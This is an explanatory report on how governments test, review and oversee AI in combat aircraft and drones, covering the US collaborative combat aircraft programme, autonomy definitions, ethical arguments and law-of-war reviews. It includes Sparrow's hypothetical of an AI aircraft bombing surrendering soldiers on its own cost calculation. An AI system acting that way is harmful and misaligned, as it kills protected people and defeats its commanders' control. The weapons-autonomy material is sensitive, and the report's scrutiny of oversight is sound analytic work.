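# Testing and oversight of AI in military combat aircraft and drones

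## What AI does in combat aircraft and drones, and who checks it

Governments test and oversee AI in combat aircraft and drones through legal reviews, trials, approvals and inspections. These are meant to ensure that the software in a weapon does what commanders intend, and that identifiable people answer for the use of force. The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Department of Defense, which issued the policy, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, and official papers use both names.

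The term "AI" is too broad to be useful to a tester. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the software that armed forces use or may soon use, and argues that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. For example, facial-recognition software may be less accurate for some ethnic groups. A program that summarises intercepted radio calls largely avoids that problem, but it may misinterpret a local dialect. In combat aircraft and drones, AI mainly does four jobs: flying the aircraft, carrying out mission tactics, recognising and homing in on targets, and advising commanders.

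### The four jobs

Flying is the most familiar of these tasks. Software keeps the aircraft stable, follows a route, takes off and lands. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril designed for the US Air Force, took off and landed by itself on its first flight at the end of October 2025, according to Aeronautics Magazine's *Air Force Achieves Breakthrough in Pilot Drone Teaming with F-22 Test*. A tester can usually write down the right answer in advance, such as a height, a speed or a spot on the runway. Faults can still be serious. A rival jet, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off in April 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that the jet's test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix.

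Mission autonomy is a separate layer of software that turns a broad order into manoeuvres and tactics. There are many acceptable ways to obey an order such as "cover my left side", so testers have no single right answer to compare the software's behaviour with. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot sent high-level commands to a YFQ-44A drone, and its onboard software worked out how to carry them out, flew the manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks, ExecutiveGov reported. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software, Airforce Technology noted. The public evidence therefore shows that a pilot could direct the drone, but little about how well it fought.

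Some mission software is harder to check because no programmer wrote its tactics. The German firm Helsing built its Centaur system with reinforcement learning, so the program learned by trial and error in simulated air combat. Centaur has since flown a Saab Gripen E, with a person on board to supervise, against a second Gripen flown by a human pilot. Reviewers cannot tell from the code what such a program will do in a given fight, so they have to rely mostly on testing.

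The third job is recognising a target and steering towards it. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, TAF Drones sells a "Last Mile module" that lets the drone complete its attack without the link, even against a moving target. The drone then has to stay on the object the operator chose. As evidence that their systems can do this, manufacturers tend to cite the size of their training data. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace advertises an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose targeting software was trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this is about four to nine hours of footage, depending on the playback speed. The comparison is a little unfair, since developers can pick still images for their variety, while film is mostly repetitive. Even so, a frame count is weak evidence, and an evaluator would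 want to know which weather, viewing angles and decoys the frames contain.

Advising commanders is the AI job furthest from the aircraft. The Israeli military's Lavender system is essentially a database of people that combines phone call patterns, message metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person. It then ranks people by score and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel says a human operator must approve every strike on a target Gospel proposes.

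The risk with a decision aid of this kind, which doesn't fire weapons itself, is that people may approve a recommendation on its list because the computer made it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Testers would miss it if they tested only the software.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, described a revision of the US targeting manual that commanders approved in April without announcing it. The revised manual describes a possible future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because the official was describing current practice.

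### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons

The most widely used definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They depend on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the software is.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A "specific target group" has to be a particular set of things, such as one formation of enemy tanks; "any tank of this model" is too broad. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries a warhead and dives into its target, were semi-autonomous. An operator flew the drone and chose the target, and the onboard guidance could finish the dive if the link failed.

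Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radars. People decide to launch it but do not choose which radar it attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Harpy to show how old this capability is.

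An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, but is designed so that an operator can step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", where the loop is the cycle of finding, choosing and striking a target. In common shorthand, a person is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

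The Altius also shows that hardware alone does not determine which label applies. It can reportedly run the whole cycle on its own, and the sales material describes the operator as a supervisor. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use.

An uncrewed jet can have different levels of autonomy depending on its setting, even though its airframe, sensors and missiles stay the same. Suppose a jet has three settings. On the first, a pilot marks two enemy fighters and the jet may fire only at those two, so it is semi-autonomous. On the second, the jet may fire at any enemy fighter inside a defined block of airspace while the pilot watches and can cancel, so it is operator-supervised. On the third, the jet may fire at any enemy fighter in that block and the pilot cannot cancel,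 so it is autonomous and unsupervised. Jamming could make the second setting very like the third mid-flight, because a supervisor without a working link cannot stop an attack. An evaluator therefore has to ask which modes the weapon has, which of them officials have approved, and what happens when the link drops.

Decision aids do not fit neatly into this scheme, because the directive covers only weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon could make this change in an update to the directive. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the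 latest public version.

### The collaborative combat aircraft programme

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets called collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which fly and fight under the direction of a crewed fighter such as the F-35. They are meant to carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming, and to take risks that pilots would otherwise face. The first batch has two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force announced production contracts for both and dropped the "Y", which marks a prototype, from their names. The price is classified, but Air & Space Forces Magazine put the target at about a third of the cost of an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million each. In June the Air Force spoke of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September it planned to have at least 500 by 2032, out of an eventual fleet of about 1,000 (Trevithick,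 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The Air Force describes the 500 as combat-ready and semi-autonomous.

The U.S. Air Force contracts for mission software separately from the aircraft, an approach it calls "software sold separately" in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned set of technical standards lets the same software move from one aircraft type to another, which helps the Air Force avoid depending on one company. But this arrangement makes checking harder. The Air Force committed to building the aircraft about a year before it was due to choose their combat software, and good test results for one pairing of aircraft and software do not automatically apply to another.

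After a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a simulated target in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force stated in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator alone decides on release. General Dale White said in the same statement that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The Air Force did not specify those parameters. Both statements can be true if the pilot names the target and the software handles the timing. If the pilot can set only an area of sky and a type of aircraft, the software is selecting targets and the jet is an autonomous weapon under the directive.

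### What the different tests are for

Developmental testing looks for faults and checks that the system meets its requirements while engineers are still designing it. In operational testing, which comes later, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it works for its mission. A drone can pass developmental testing and fail operational testing, for instance because tired soldiers misread its display. For the CCA prototypes, the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* describes developmental testing led by the manufacturers, independent evaluations at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and operational assessments by an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

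Verification and validation apply to both. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the intended use. Suppose a specification requires software to find 95 per cent of the tanks in a set of test photographs. To verify the software, testers run it on the photographs and count the tanks it finds. To validate it, they must judge whether results from photographs of clean tanks in summer are a good guide to how well it will find muddy tanks under netting in winter. Validation is often harder for software that learned from examples, because a high score does not show whether the test photographs resemble the conditions of use.

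Directive 3000.09 requires all of this for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes, and it includes an enemy who adapts among realistic conditions. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements (force used against people or objects that nobody meant to attack) to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. Someone has to decide what level is acceptable, because testing cannot determine that.

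### Who can stop what

Seven kinds of body check a system. Their powers differ a good deal, and some of the best-known ones cannot halt anything directly.

| Body | US example | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | The Air Force office that buys CCA | Delivery of, or full payment for, an aircraft or software version that falls short |
| Test wing | 412th Test Wing, Edwards Air Force Base | A test flight or weapon release that it judges unsafe |
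| Independent test office | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | An inadequate operational test plan on a major programme; its verdict on the weapon itself is advice |
| Lawyers | Military department lawyers, with the Pentagon's General Counsel | The purchase or modification of a weapon that would break domestic or international law |
| Senior officials | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Formal development or fielding of an autonomous weapon that needs senior review |
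| Auditors | Government Accountability Office | Nothing directly; they publish what they find |
| Legislature | Congress | Spending, and any practice it chooses to forbid by law |

The first five all belong to the department that wants the weapon. The working group that supports the senior officials consists solely of federal employees and serving military personnel, and the directive gives outside auditors no part in the process. Insiders have the advantage of security clearances and technical data, but they also share a chain of command that is pressing for speed. Congress is outside that chain and controls the money. The Air Force has asked for $996.5 million to buy CCA in fiscal 2027. However, much of what Congress learns about autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon's own notices and yearly reports.

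### The order of the checks

1. Legal limits. Lawyers establish whether the law of war permits the weapon at all, and in what circumstances.
2. Classification and approval. Officials decide which category the system falls into, mode by mode, and whether it needs senior review.
3. Test requirements. The programme and its testers write down what the software must do and how much evidence will be enough.
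4. Flight tests, which begin in simulation and end with live weapons.
5. Tests of human supervision. Evaluators find out whether operators understand what the system is doing and can stop it in time, and whether commanders question a decision aid or simply accept its list.
6. Fielding and monitoring. Units receive the weapon, record its failures, and send changed software back for testing.
7. Outside oversight by legislatures, auditors, courts and sometimes the companies that supply the software.

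When an autonomous weapon needs senior review, American lawyers and senior officials examine it before formal development and again before fielding. They may have to review it again if its algorithms, its targets or the places where it will fight change substantially.

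## The ethical arguments for testing and human control

Testing and human control address different moral worries. Test results are relevant to the fear that autonomous weapons will kill civilians by mistake, but they mean little to someone who thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill, however well it chooses. An official who approves a weapon needs to know which worry each check addresses.

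### Errors against civilians

*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, made the best-known practical case against these weapons. Its main argument has four steps:

1. The law of war requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain.
2. Both tasks often depend on reading people's intentions and weighing very different things against each other.
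3. Machines cannot do this reliably, and perhaps never will.
4. A weapon that selects its own targets would therefore kill civilians unlawfully, so states should ban it in advance.

The report gives the hypothetical example of a mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier would probably understand the scene, but a machine in the soldier's place might register one person running towards it and two people with weapons. Human Rights Watch (2014) later repeated the call for a ban in a paper that responded to the main objections.

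The law leaves a lot to interpretation. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do serious enough harm, causes that harm in a single step, and is meant to help one side against the other. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) points out that whoever applies this test has to work out motives, causes and tactics. A man who fires a rifle to protect his family from looters would not meet the test, but on camera he may look like someone who does.

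Still, step 3 is a claim about technology that can be true in one setting and false in another. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, suggested in 2013 that a machine set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, while one that had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

Test data can answer this argument if the tests match the setting in which the weapon will be used, but an overall score is not enough. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* faults critics for treating reliability as a simple measure, and manufacturers' claims should be checked for the same mistake. Suppose software recognises every tank and mistakes only 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. On a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out about 20 targets, and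 half of them would be civilian.

### The human soldier as the standard

The roboticist Ronald Arkin compares machines with real soldiers rather than with perfection. He argues that soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and that machines have none of these motives. A machine can also take risks that no commander should ask of a person. A well-designed machine could therefore obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and fewer people would be wrongly killed. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack its rules class as unlawful.

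Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* defends this standard and notes that Arkin's evidence on soldiers comes mainly from a US Army medical survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten of those troops said they had mistreated civilians, for instance by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. The survey is good evidence that the human record on the ground is poor, but much weaker evidence about fighter pilots, who rarely meet civilians face to face.

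Heyns accepted part of Arkin's case, agreeing that a frightened soldier may shoot a stranger at once, whereas a robot can move closer and hold its fire until someone shoots at it. But he worried about machines that can meet the minimum standard but never exceed it. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that people can feel mercy and may decline to kill even when killing is permissible.

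Asaro also gives two practical answers. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, and so removes much of their fear, without handing the decision to fire to a machine. And if software can tell civilians from fighters better than people can, it could advise them instead of replacing them. Both answers work well for a drone that circles a village with a good radio link. They are weaker for a jet whose link the enemy is jamming, or whose pilot has two seconds to react.

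If the human record is the standard, someone still has to decide how many errors to allow. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, borrow an idea from engineering. Every bridge has a tolerance level, meaning the degree of reliability that its builders owe the public given the costs and risks. They argue that an autonomous weapon should have one too, and that it must satisfy two conditions. Let r1 be the risk of wrongful death that civilians face from an all-human force, and r2 the risk they face from a force that includes autonomous weapons. Then:

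- r2 must be lower than r1;
- r2 must be as low as technology can feasibly make it.

The stricter condition sets the level. The first condition protects individual civilians, not just the total. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that about 40 will die. One policy would cut the deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for a million of those people to 1 in 100,000. They reject it because it would put those people in more danger to make everyone else safer. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. About 10 people die, and although the benefit is unequal, nobody is worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could be like the second policy, because the attacker's own troops would face no risk and civilians on the other side would face less than before.

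Simpson and Müller's argument is the most useful one for a tester because it turns a moral demand into something measurable. They would have governments set in advance the acceptable error rate that Directive 3000.09 leaves open, test weapons against it and license only those that pass. The hard part is measuring how often human crews hit the wrong target in the same mission. Without that figure, a programme cannot show that its software does better.

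The comparison also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. If autonomous aircraft halved the civilian deaths per strike, but commanders ordered three times as many strikes because they no longer risked pilots, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Heyns warned of this problem in general terms, and Simpson and Müller call the worry serious but leave it unresolved. Flight tests cannot settle it because it concerns how readily governments use force, which is a matter for legislatures.

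### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a case that greater accuracy would not fix. An aircraft under the control of advanced AI bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system recognised the surrender and attacked anyway, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom a court should try here, and argues as follows:

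1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer, because the system learns from experience and does things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot, because the system chose the target and the order did not determine its choice.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
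5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing enemies when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He grants that existing weapons are like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot is responsible for a stray shell. His argument applies to machines that in some real sense form and revise their own goals. The US directive uses "autonomous" much more broadly, to include the Harpy drone, whose user knows that it will attack radars and can be held responsible for that. Helsing's Centaur is less predictable because it learned its tactics, but its engineers chose what it would learn.

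Sparrow's best support is a comparison with child soldiers. Children act for themselves, so their commanders don't fully control them, yet they are too young to bear full blame. Machines could end up in the same position. Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison. They argue that when abducted children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, its leader Joseph Kony is plainly responsible. Giving a lethal task to someone only partly able to do it is negligent, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, arguing that the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them is incoherent.

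The negligence reply seems right for any currently foreseeable weapon, but it leaves a smaller gap in responsibility, as Simpson and Müller admit. If engineers, officials and commanders all do their jobs and the weapon still kills a civilian within its permitted error rate, nobody is to blame, though someone may still owe compensation. They compare this to a sound bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years.

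The safeguard relevant to this argument is naming a person who is accountable. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, which they call a "blank check". Sparrow's worry about fairness is much weaker if that person volunteers. Heyns also suggested assigning responsibility in advance, along with onboard recorders and a compulsory review of the footage after every lethal use. But he noted that commanders are traditionally liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it. Accepting responsibility in advance means little if the person has not seen the test results or could not understand them.

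Requiring a human to approve each shot does not remove the problem either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot fires, the pilot made the final decision but relied on a judgment that somebody else has to answer for.

### Acting for moral reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, makes two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however much the technology improves. The first is that machines cannot exercise moral judgment, because they could do so only if someone could write that judgment down as a complete set of rules. Many philosophers think nobody can, because following any set of rules, however subtle, would be plainly wrong in some cases.

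The philosopher John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), doubted the argument's first step, that programmers must write out all the rules of moral judgment, because machine learning lets a system infer patterns from examples. His objection has since gained support. Nobody wrote down Centaur's tactics, for instance. It is unclear whether a system could learn moral judgment in the same way, but the argument can no longer take its first step for granted.

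Danaher also imagines a choice between a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5 per cent of the time. It seems strange to prefer the soldier.

Purves and his co-authors reply with their second argument, which draws on just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on the ethics of war. The theory requires fighters to act for the right reasons as well as to do the right thing. A soldier may hold fire because the person ahead is a civilian and killing civilians is wrong, whereas a machine holds fire because a score fell below a threshold. In their view, a machine cannot act for a moral reason, so there is something wrong with letting it make life-and-death decisions, though other considerations could outweigh this.

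Another problem for this argument is that some real soldiers kill out of hatred. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. James Simpson (2024), who is not Müller's co-author, also concludes in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that the argument is unsound. The argument probably has some weight when human and machine perform about equally, but it is hard to see how it could justify the extra wrongful deaths in Danaher's example.

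Testing cannot do much to address the objection that a machine has no moral reason for killing, because testers can observe only what a system does. A rule that a person must choose each target does help, because the reason for killing is then that person's, even if software aims and times the shot. Human weapon release on the CCA would satisfy this rule if the operator selects the particular aircraft to be attacked.

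### The wrong of being killed by a machine

Asaro objects to letting machines make the decision to kill at all. He argues that everyone has a right to life, and that a state or soldier may override it only after considering whether killing is justified in the particular case. Only a person can do this, because it involves asking what a life is worth and whether a rule fits the situation. He concludes that a killing initiated by a machine is arbitrary, even if the target was lawful and a human would have chosen the same one. He compares this to a court, where a program that reached correct verdicts more often than judges would still deny the accused a hearing.

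Heyns applied the same reasoning to enemy fighters, who have no general immunity from attack. He believed that a person must decide to kill and bear the moral weight of each death. If it is inherently wrong for machines to make that decision, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify using them.

The obvious reply is that modern war is already impersonal. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to later work by Sparrow, argues that autonomous weapons show enemies no less respect than weapons that armies already accept. Simpson and Müller cite artillery, which nobody now considers an insult to the people it kills, and expect the horror of robots to fade as they become familiar. Asaro could answer that an artillery officer at least decides to fire, but that officer often knows only that enemy troops are somewhere in a wood and considers none of them individually. Unless Asaro's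 standard demands more than that, which would condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare, a commander who sends an autonomous jet against a known enemy squadron may come close to meeting it.

Testing cannot resolve the dignity argument, which would apply even to a weapon that never made an error. Only a limit on what the weapon may do without a person can address it, whether that limit comes from a treaty, a national policy or the settings that officials approve.

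Once such a limit exists, testing has the secondary role of showing whether a promised human decision is real, though it cannot show whether morality requires one. Asaro says the person must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. Someone who presses a button as a list of targets scrolls past "may be no better than an automaton". Evaluators can check for all of these conditions, and for automation bias. By Asaro's standard, human approval of Gospel's targets counts as a human decision only if it meets these conditions.

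### The duty to spare pilots

Strawser, one of the critics above, had argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty to use drones if doing so lets them achieve a just aim without exposing their own people to lethal risk, unless the risk itself does some good. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) extends this duty to protecting people from the psychological and moral harm of killing. It concludes only that states should not ban autonomous weapons for now.

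The first version of the duty supports taking the pilot out of the cockpit, but doesn't by itself support letting the aircraft decide without a human, because a remotely controlled aircraft protects its pilot just as well. That further step needs a military reason, and Sparrow gave two in 2007 while arguing against these weapons. In air combat, the time to react may become too short for a human, and the radio link is an obvious target for the enemy. In either case, a jet that has to wait for permission may be lost, along with the crewed fighter it was protecting.

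To check this argument in operational testing, evaluators should compare the jet's unsupervised and supervised modes under realistic jamming and count how many crewed aircraft survive in each. Comparing the jet only with crewed fighters would credit autonomy with a benefit that comes mostly from having no pilot on board. The version of the argument about psychological harm needs different evidence, such as studies of drone crews. It is also in tension with the view of Heyns, who thought somebody ought to feel the weight of a killing.

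### Air combat compared with strikes on people

Most of these arguments apply differently to air-to-air combat. Simpson and Müller list it among the settings where autonomous weapons could most obviously meet their two conditions, because civilians are rarely present or are easy to identify. In the earlier tank example, half the targets were civilian because civilian vehicles were so common. If the area instead contains 20 enemy fighters and one airliner, the same 1 per cent error rate gives a 1 in 100 chance of targeting the airliner.

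Errors in the air should be rarer than errors on the ground, but a single one can be far worse because an airliner might have 200 people on board. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian passenger jet near Tehran and killed all 176 people on it. Friendly aircraft are also at risk.

The argument from moral reasons is also weaker when the target is an enemy fighter aircraft. An aircraft on a combat mission is a military target because of what it is, so deciding to attack it takes less moral interpretation than deciding whether a man with a rifle has joined the fighting. The responsibility gap is smaller too, because a commander can more easily foresee what the weapon will attack.

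The dignity argument weakens much less, because a crewed fighter is a military object with a person inside who dies if the missile hits. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest that combatants give up their right not to be attacked only when the attacker is human. On that view, an enemy pilot has accepted the risk of being killed by another pilot, but not by a machine. The objection doesn't apply if the target is an uncrewed jet, because nobody is on board.

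By contrast, all four objections apply fully to drone strikes on people. The target is a particular human being, often identified by behaviour or by a risk score like Lavender's, and civilians are usually nearby. Sparrow (2016) makes a similar distinction in *Robots and respect*. He thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against infantry in towns, but doesn't rule out more constrained roles against particular kinds of target.

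The CCA programme could fall on both sides of this distinction, because the Air Force wants the same jets for air combat and ground strikes. Approval of an autonomous mode for air combat would be a poor reason to allow it for ground strikes.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners often sum up their demands as "meaningful human control". *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), for example, calls for it over all "targeting and kill decisions". The phrase is hard to apply until someone defines it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in 2018, adapted from a theory of free will on which people control an action if it responds to reasons in the right way. It has two conditions:

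- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to pull the trigger, and a person who does may still not control the weapon if they have no idea what it will do next.

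Suppose a commander orders a CCA to clear a block of airspace of enemy aircraft so that bombers can pass through. The commander wants to protect the bombers, spare airliners and friendly jets, avoid chasing anyone across a border, and stop if the mission is cancelled. The CCA meets the tracking condition only if its behaviour changes when one of these reasons applies.

Testers can check this by changing one fact at a time. They can fly the same radar track with and without an airliner's identification signal. They can break the identification equipment on a friendly jet, have an enemy fighter turn for home, or cancel the order mid-attack. The commander should say beforehand what ought to happen in each case. Jamming complicates the last test because the cancellation may never arrive. The jet could still track the commander's reasons to some extent if it stopped attacking at a fixed time and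 at the edge of the block.

Checking the tracing condition means questioning people. Imagine that in this mode the software treats any aircraft that fails to answer an identification signal as hostile. The supplier's engineers know this, but they don't know that anyone will use the mode near an airline route. The pilot who gives the order knows about the route but not the rule. Each of them has signed the right form, but nobody understands what is about to happen, so the condition is not met. The Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft, which makes this split in knowledge more likely. Heyns had a similar worry about manufacturing, where no single person may understand how all the parts interact.

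The two conditions address much of the argument from error and most of the responsibility gap. Tracking also partly meets the demand for moral reasons, because the jet acts on people's reasons even though it has none of its own. But a jet could meet both conditions and shoot down six crewed fighters without anyone approving any of the shots. Asaro would consider those killings arbitrary, even though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say the jet was under meaningful human control.

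## What international law requires and what states are negotiating

No treaty yet specifically regulates AI in weapons. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, covers every weapon, but states disagree about whether that is enough.

### The rules that already apply

Three rules matter most for a combat aircraft or drone. They are customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the treaties that spell them out.

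- Distinction: attackers may target only fighters and military objectives. They may not attack civilians, civilian objects, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Proportionality: attackers must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

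A pilot who picks out an aircraft can apply these rules to that aircraft, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war and advises states on it. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that the user must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, throughout the area and period in which it is active. If a jet has permission to attack any enemy radar in a 40-kilometre square for three hours, for example, the commander has to consider whether refugees might be on the road beside one of those radars in the third hour. Cutting the permission to 20 minutes makes that judgement much easier.

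The kind of target matters too. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature and will still be one when the weapon arrives. A civilian bus carrying troops is a military objective only while the army uses it. If the troops get off before the strike, software that recognises buses by their shape cannot detect the change, and the weapon hits a bus that is no longer a military objective.

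The ICRC also argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse skipping a precaution. If using a slower weapon is feasible and would let a person step in to prevent civilian deaths, the law may require it. On this reading, a commander whose jet has a working radio link may have to use its supervised mode near civilians, even if the unsupervised mode reacts faster.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* goes further. It argues that when a machine chooses the target, nobody can finish verifying it when the weapon is activated, because verification concerns a specific object or person. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully use the Harpy, which has targeted radars for three decades. The ICRC's reading fits existing practice better. The ICRC accepts that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians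 and with a person supervising.

### Who has to review a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings, so outsiders rarely see a review.

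The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, before the protocol existed. It does so under its own policy, now set out in Directive 2311.01 and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes. Customary law and other treaties still bind American forces, and the Pentagon cannot know whether a weapon complies without checking. People often call these checks "Article 36 reviews", but because they rest on policy, the Pentagon can change the procedure without breaking a treaty. It now gives its lawyers only ten days for some reviews.

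### A weapons review, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an air force wants a drone that patrols for up to an hour, uses AI to recognise mobile air-defence launchers in camera images, and attacks the first one it finds without human approval. The figures below are invented.

1. Intended use. The reviewer establishes where, when and against whom the air force expects to use the drone. The legal question is whether it can comply with the law in its normal or expected use. Here the plan is to clear a route for bombers, over desert at first and perhaps over farmland later.

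2. Target types. The reviewer asks for the target profile, meaning the pattern that triggers an attack. Launchers are military by nature, which helps. But if the software really responds to "large vehicle with a raised tube on top", the profile also covers some cranes and fire engines. The reviewer needs to know what the software responds to as well as what its designers call the target.

3. Performance data. The tests show that the software recognised 94 per cent of launchers and mistook 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers. The reviewer asks for these results by terrain, weather, season and camera angle. It turns out that nearly all the tests took place in desert, so the figures tell the reviewer little about farmland.

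4. Foreseeable errors. The reviewer then works out what an error rate means on a real flight. Even if the 2 per cent figure held everywhere, a drone that sees one civilian vehicle before it reaches a launcher has a 2 per cent chance of attacking it. Over farmland it might see 50 first. If the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The reviewer also considers decoys, jamming, hacking and a launcher parked beside a clinic.

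5. Conditions on use. The reviewer might approve the drone for desert areas where reconnaissance has just found no civilian traffic, limit each patrol to 20 minutes, and require the drone to disable itself when the time is up. Use over farmland would need an operator to confirm each target, or new tests and a new review.

The same drone and software are therefore lawful in one place and probably unlawful in another, so a review that ends with only "approved" is of little use to the commander who receives the weapon. Mission planners need to know the conditions for lawful use, and ideally the software should enforce them.

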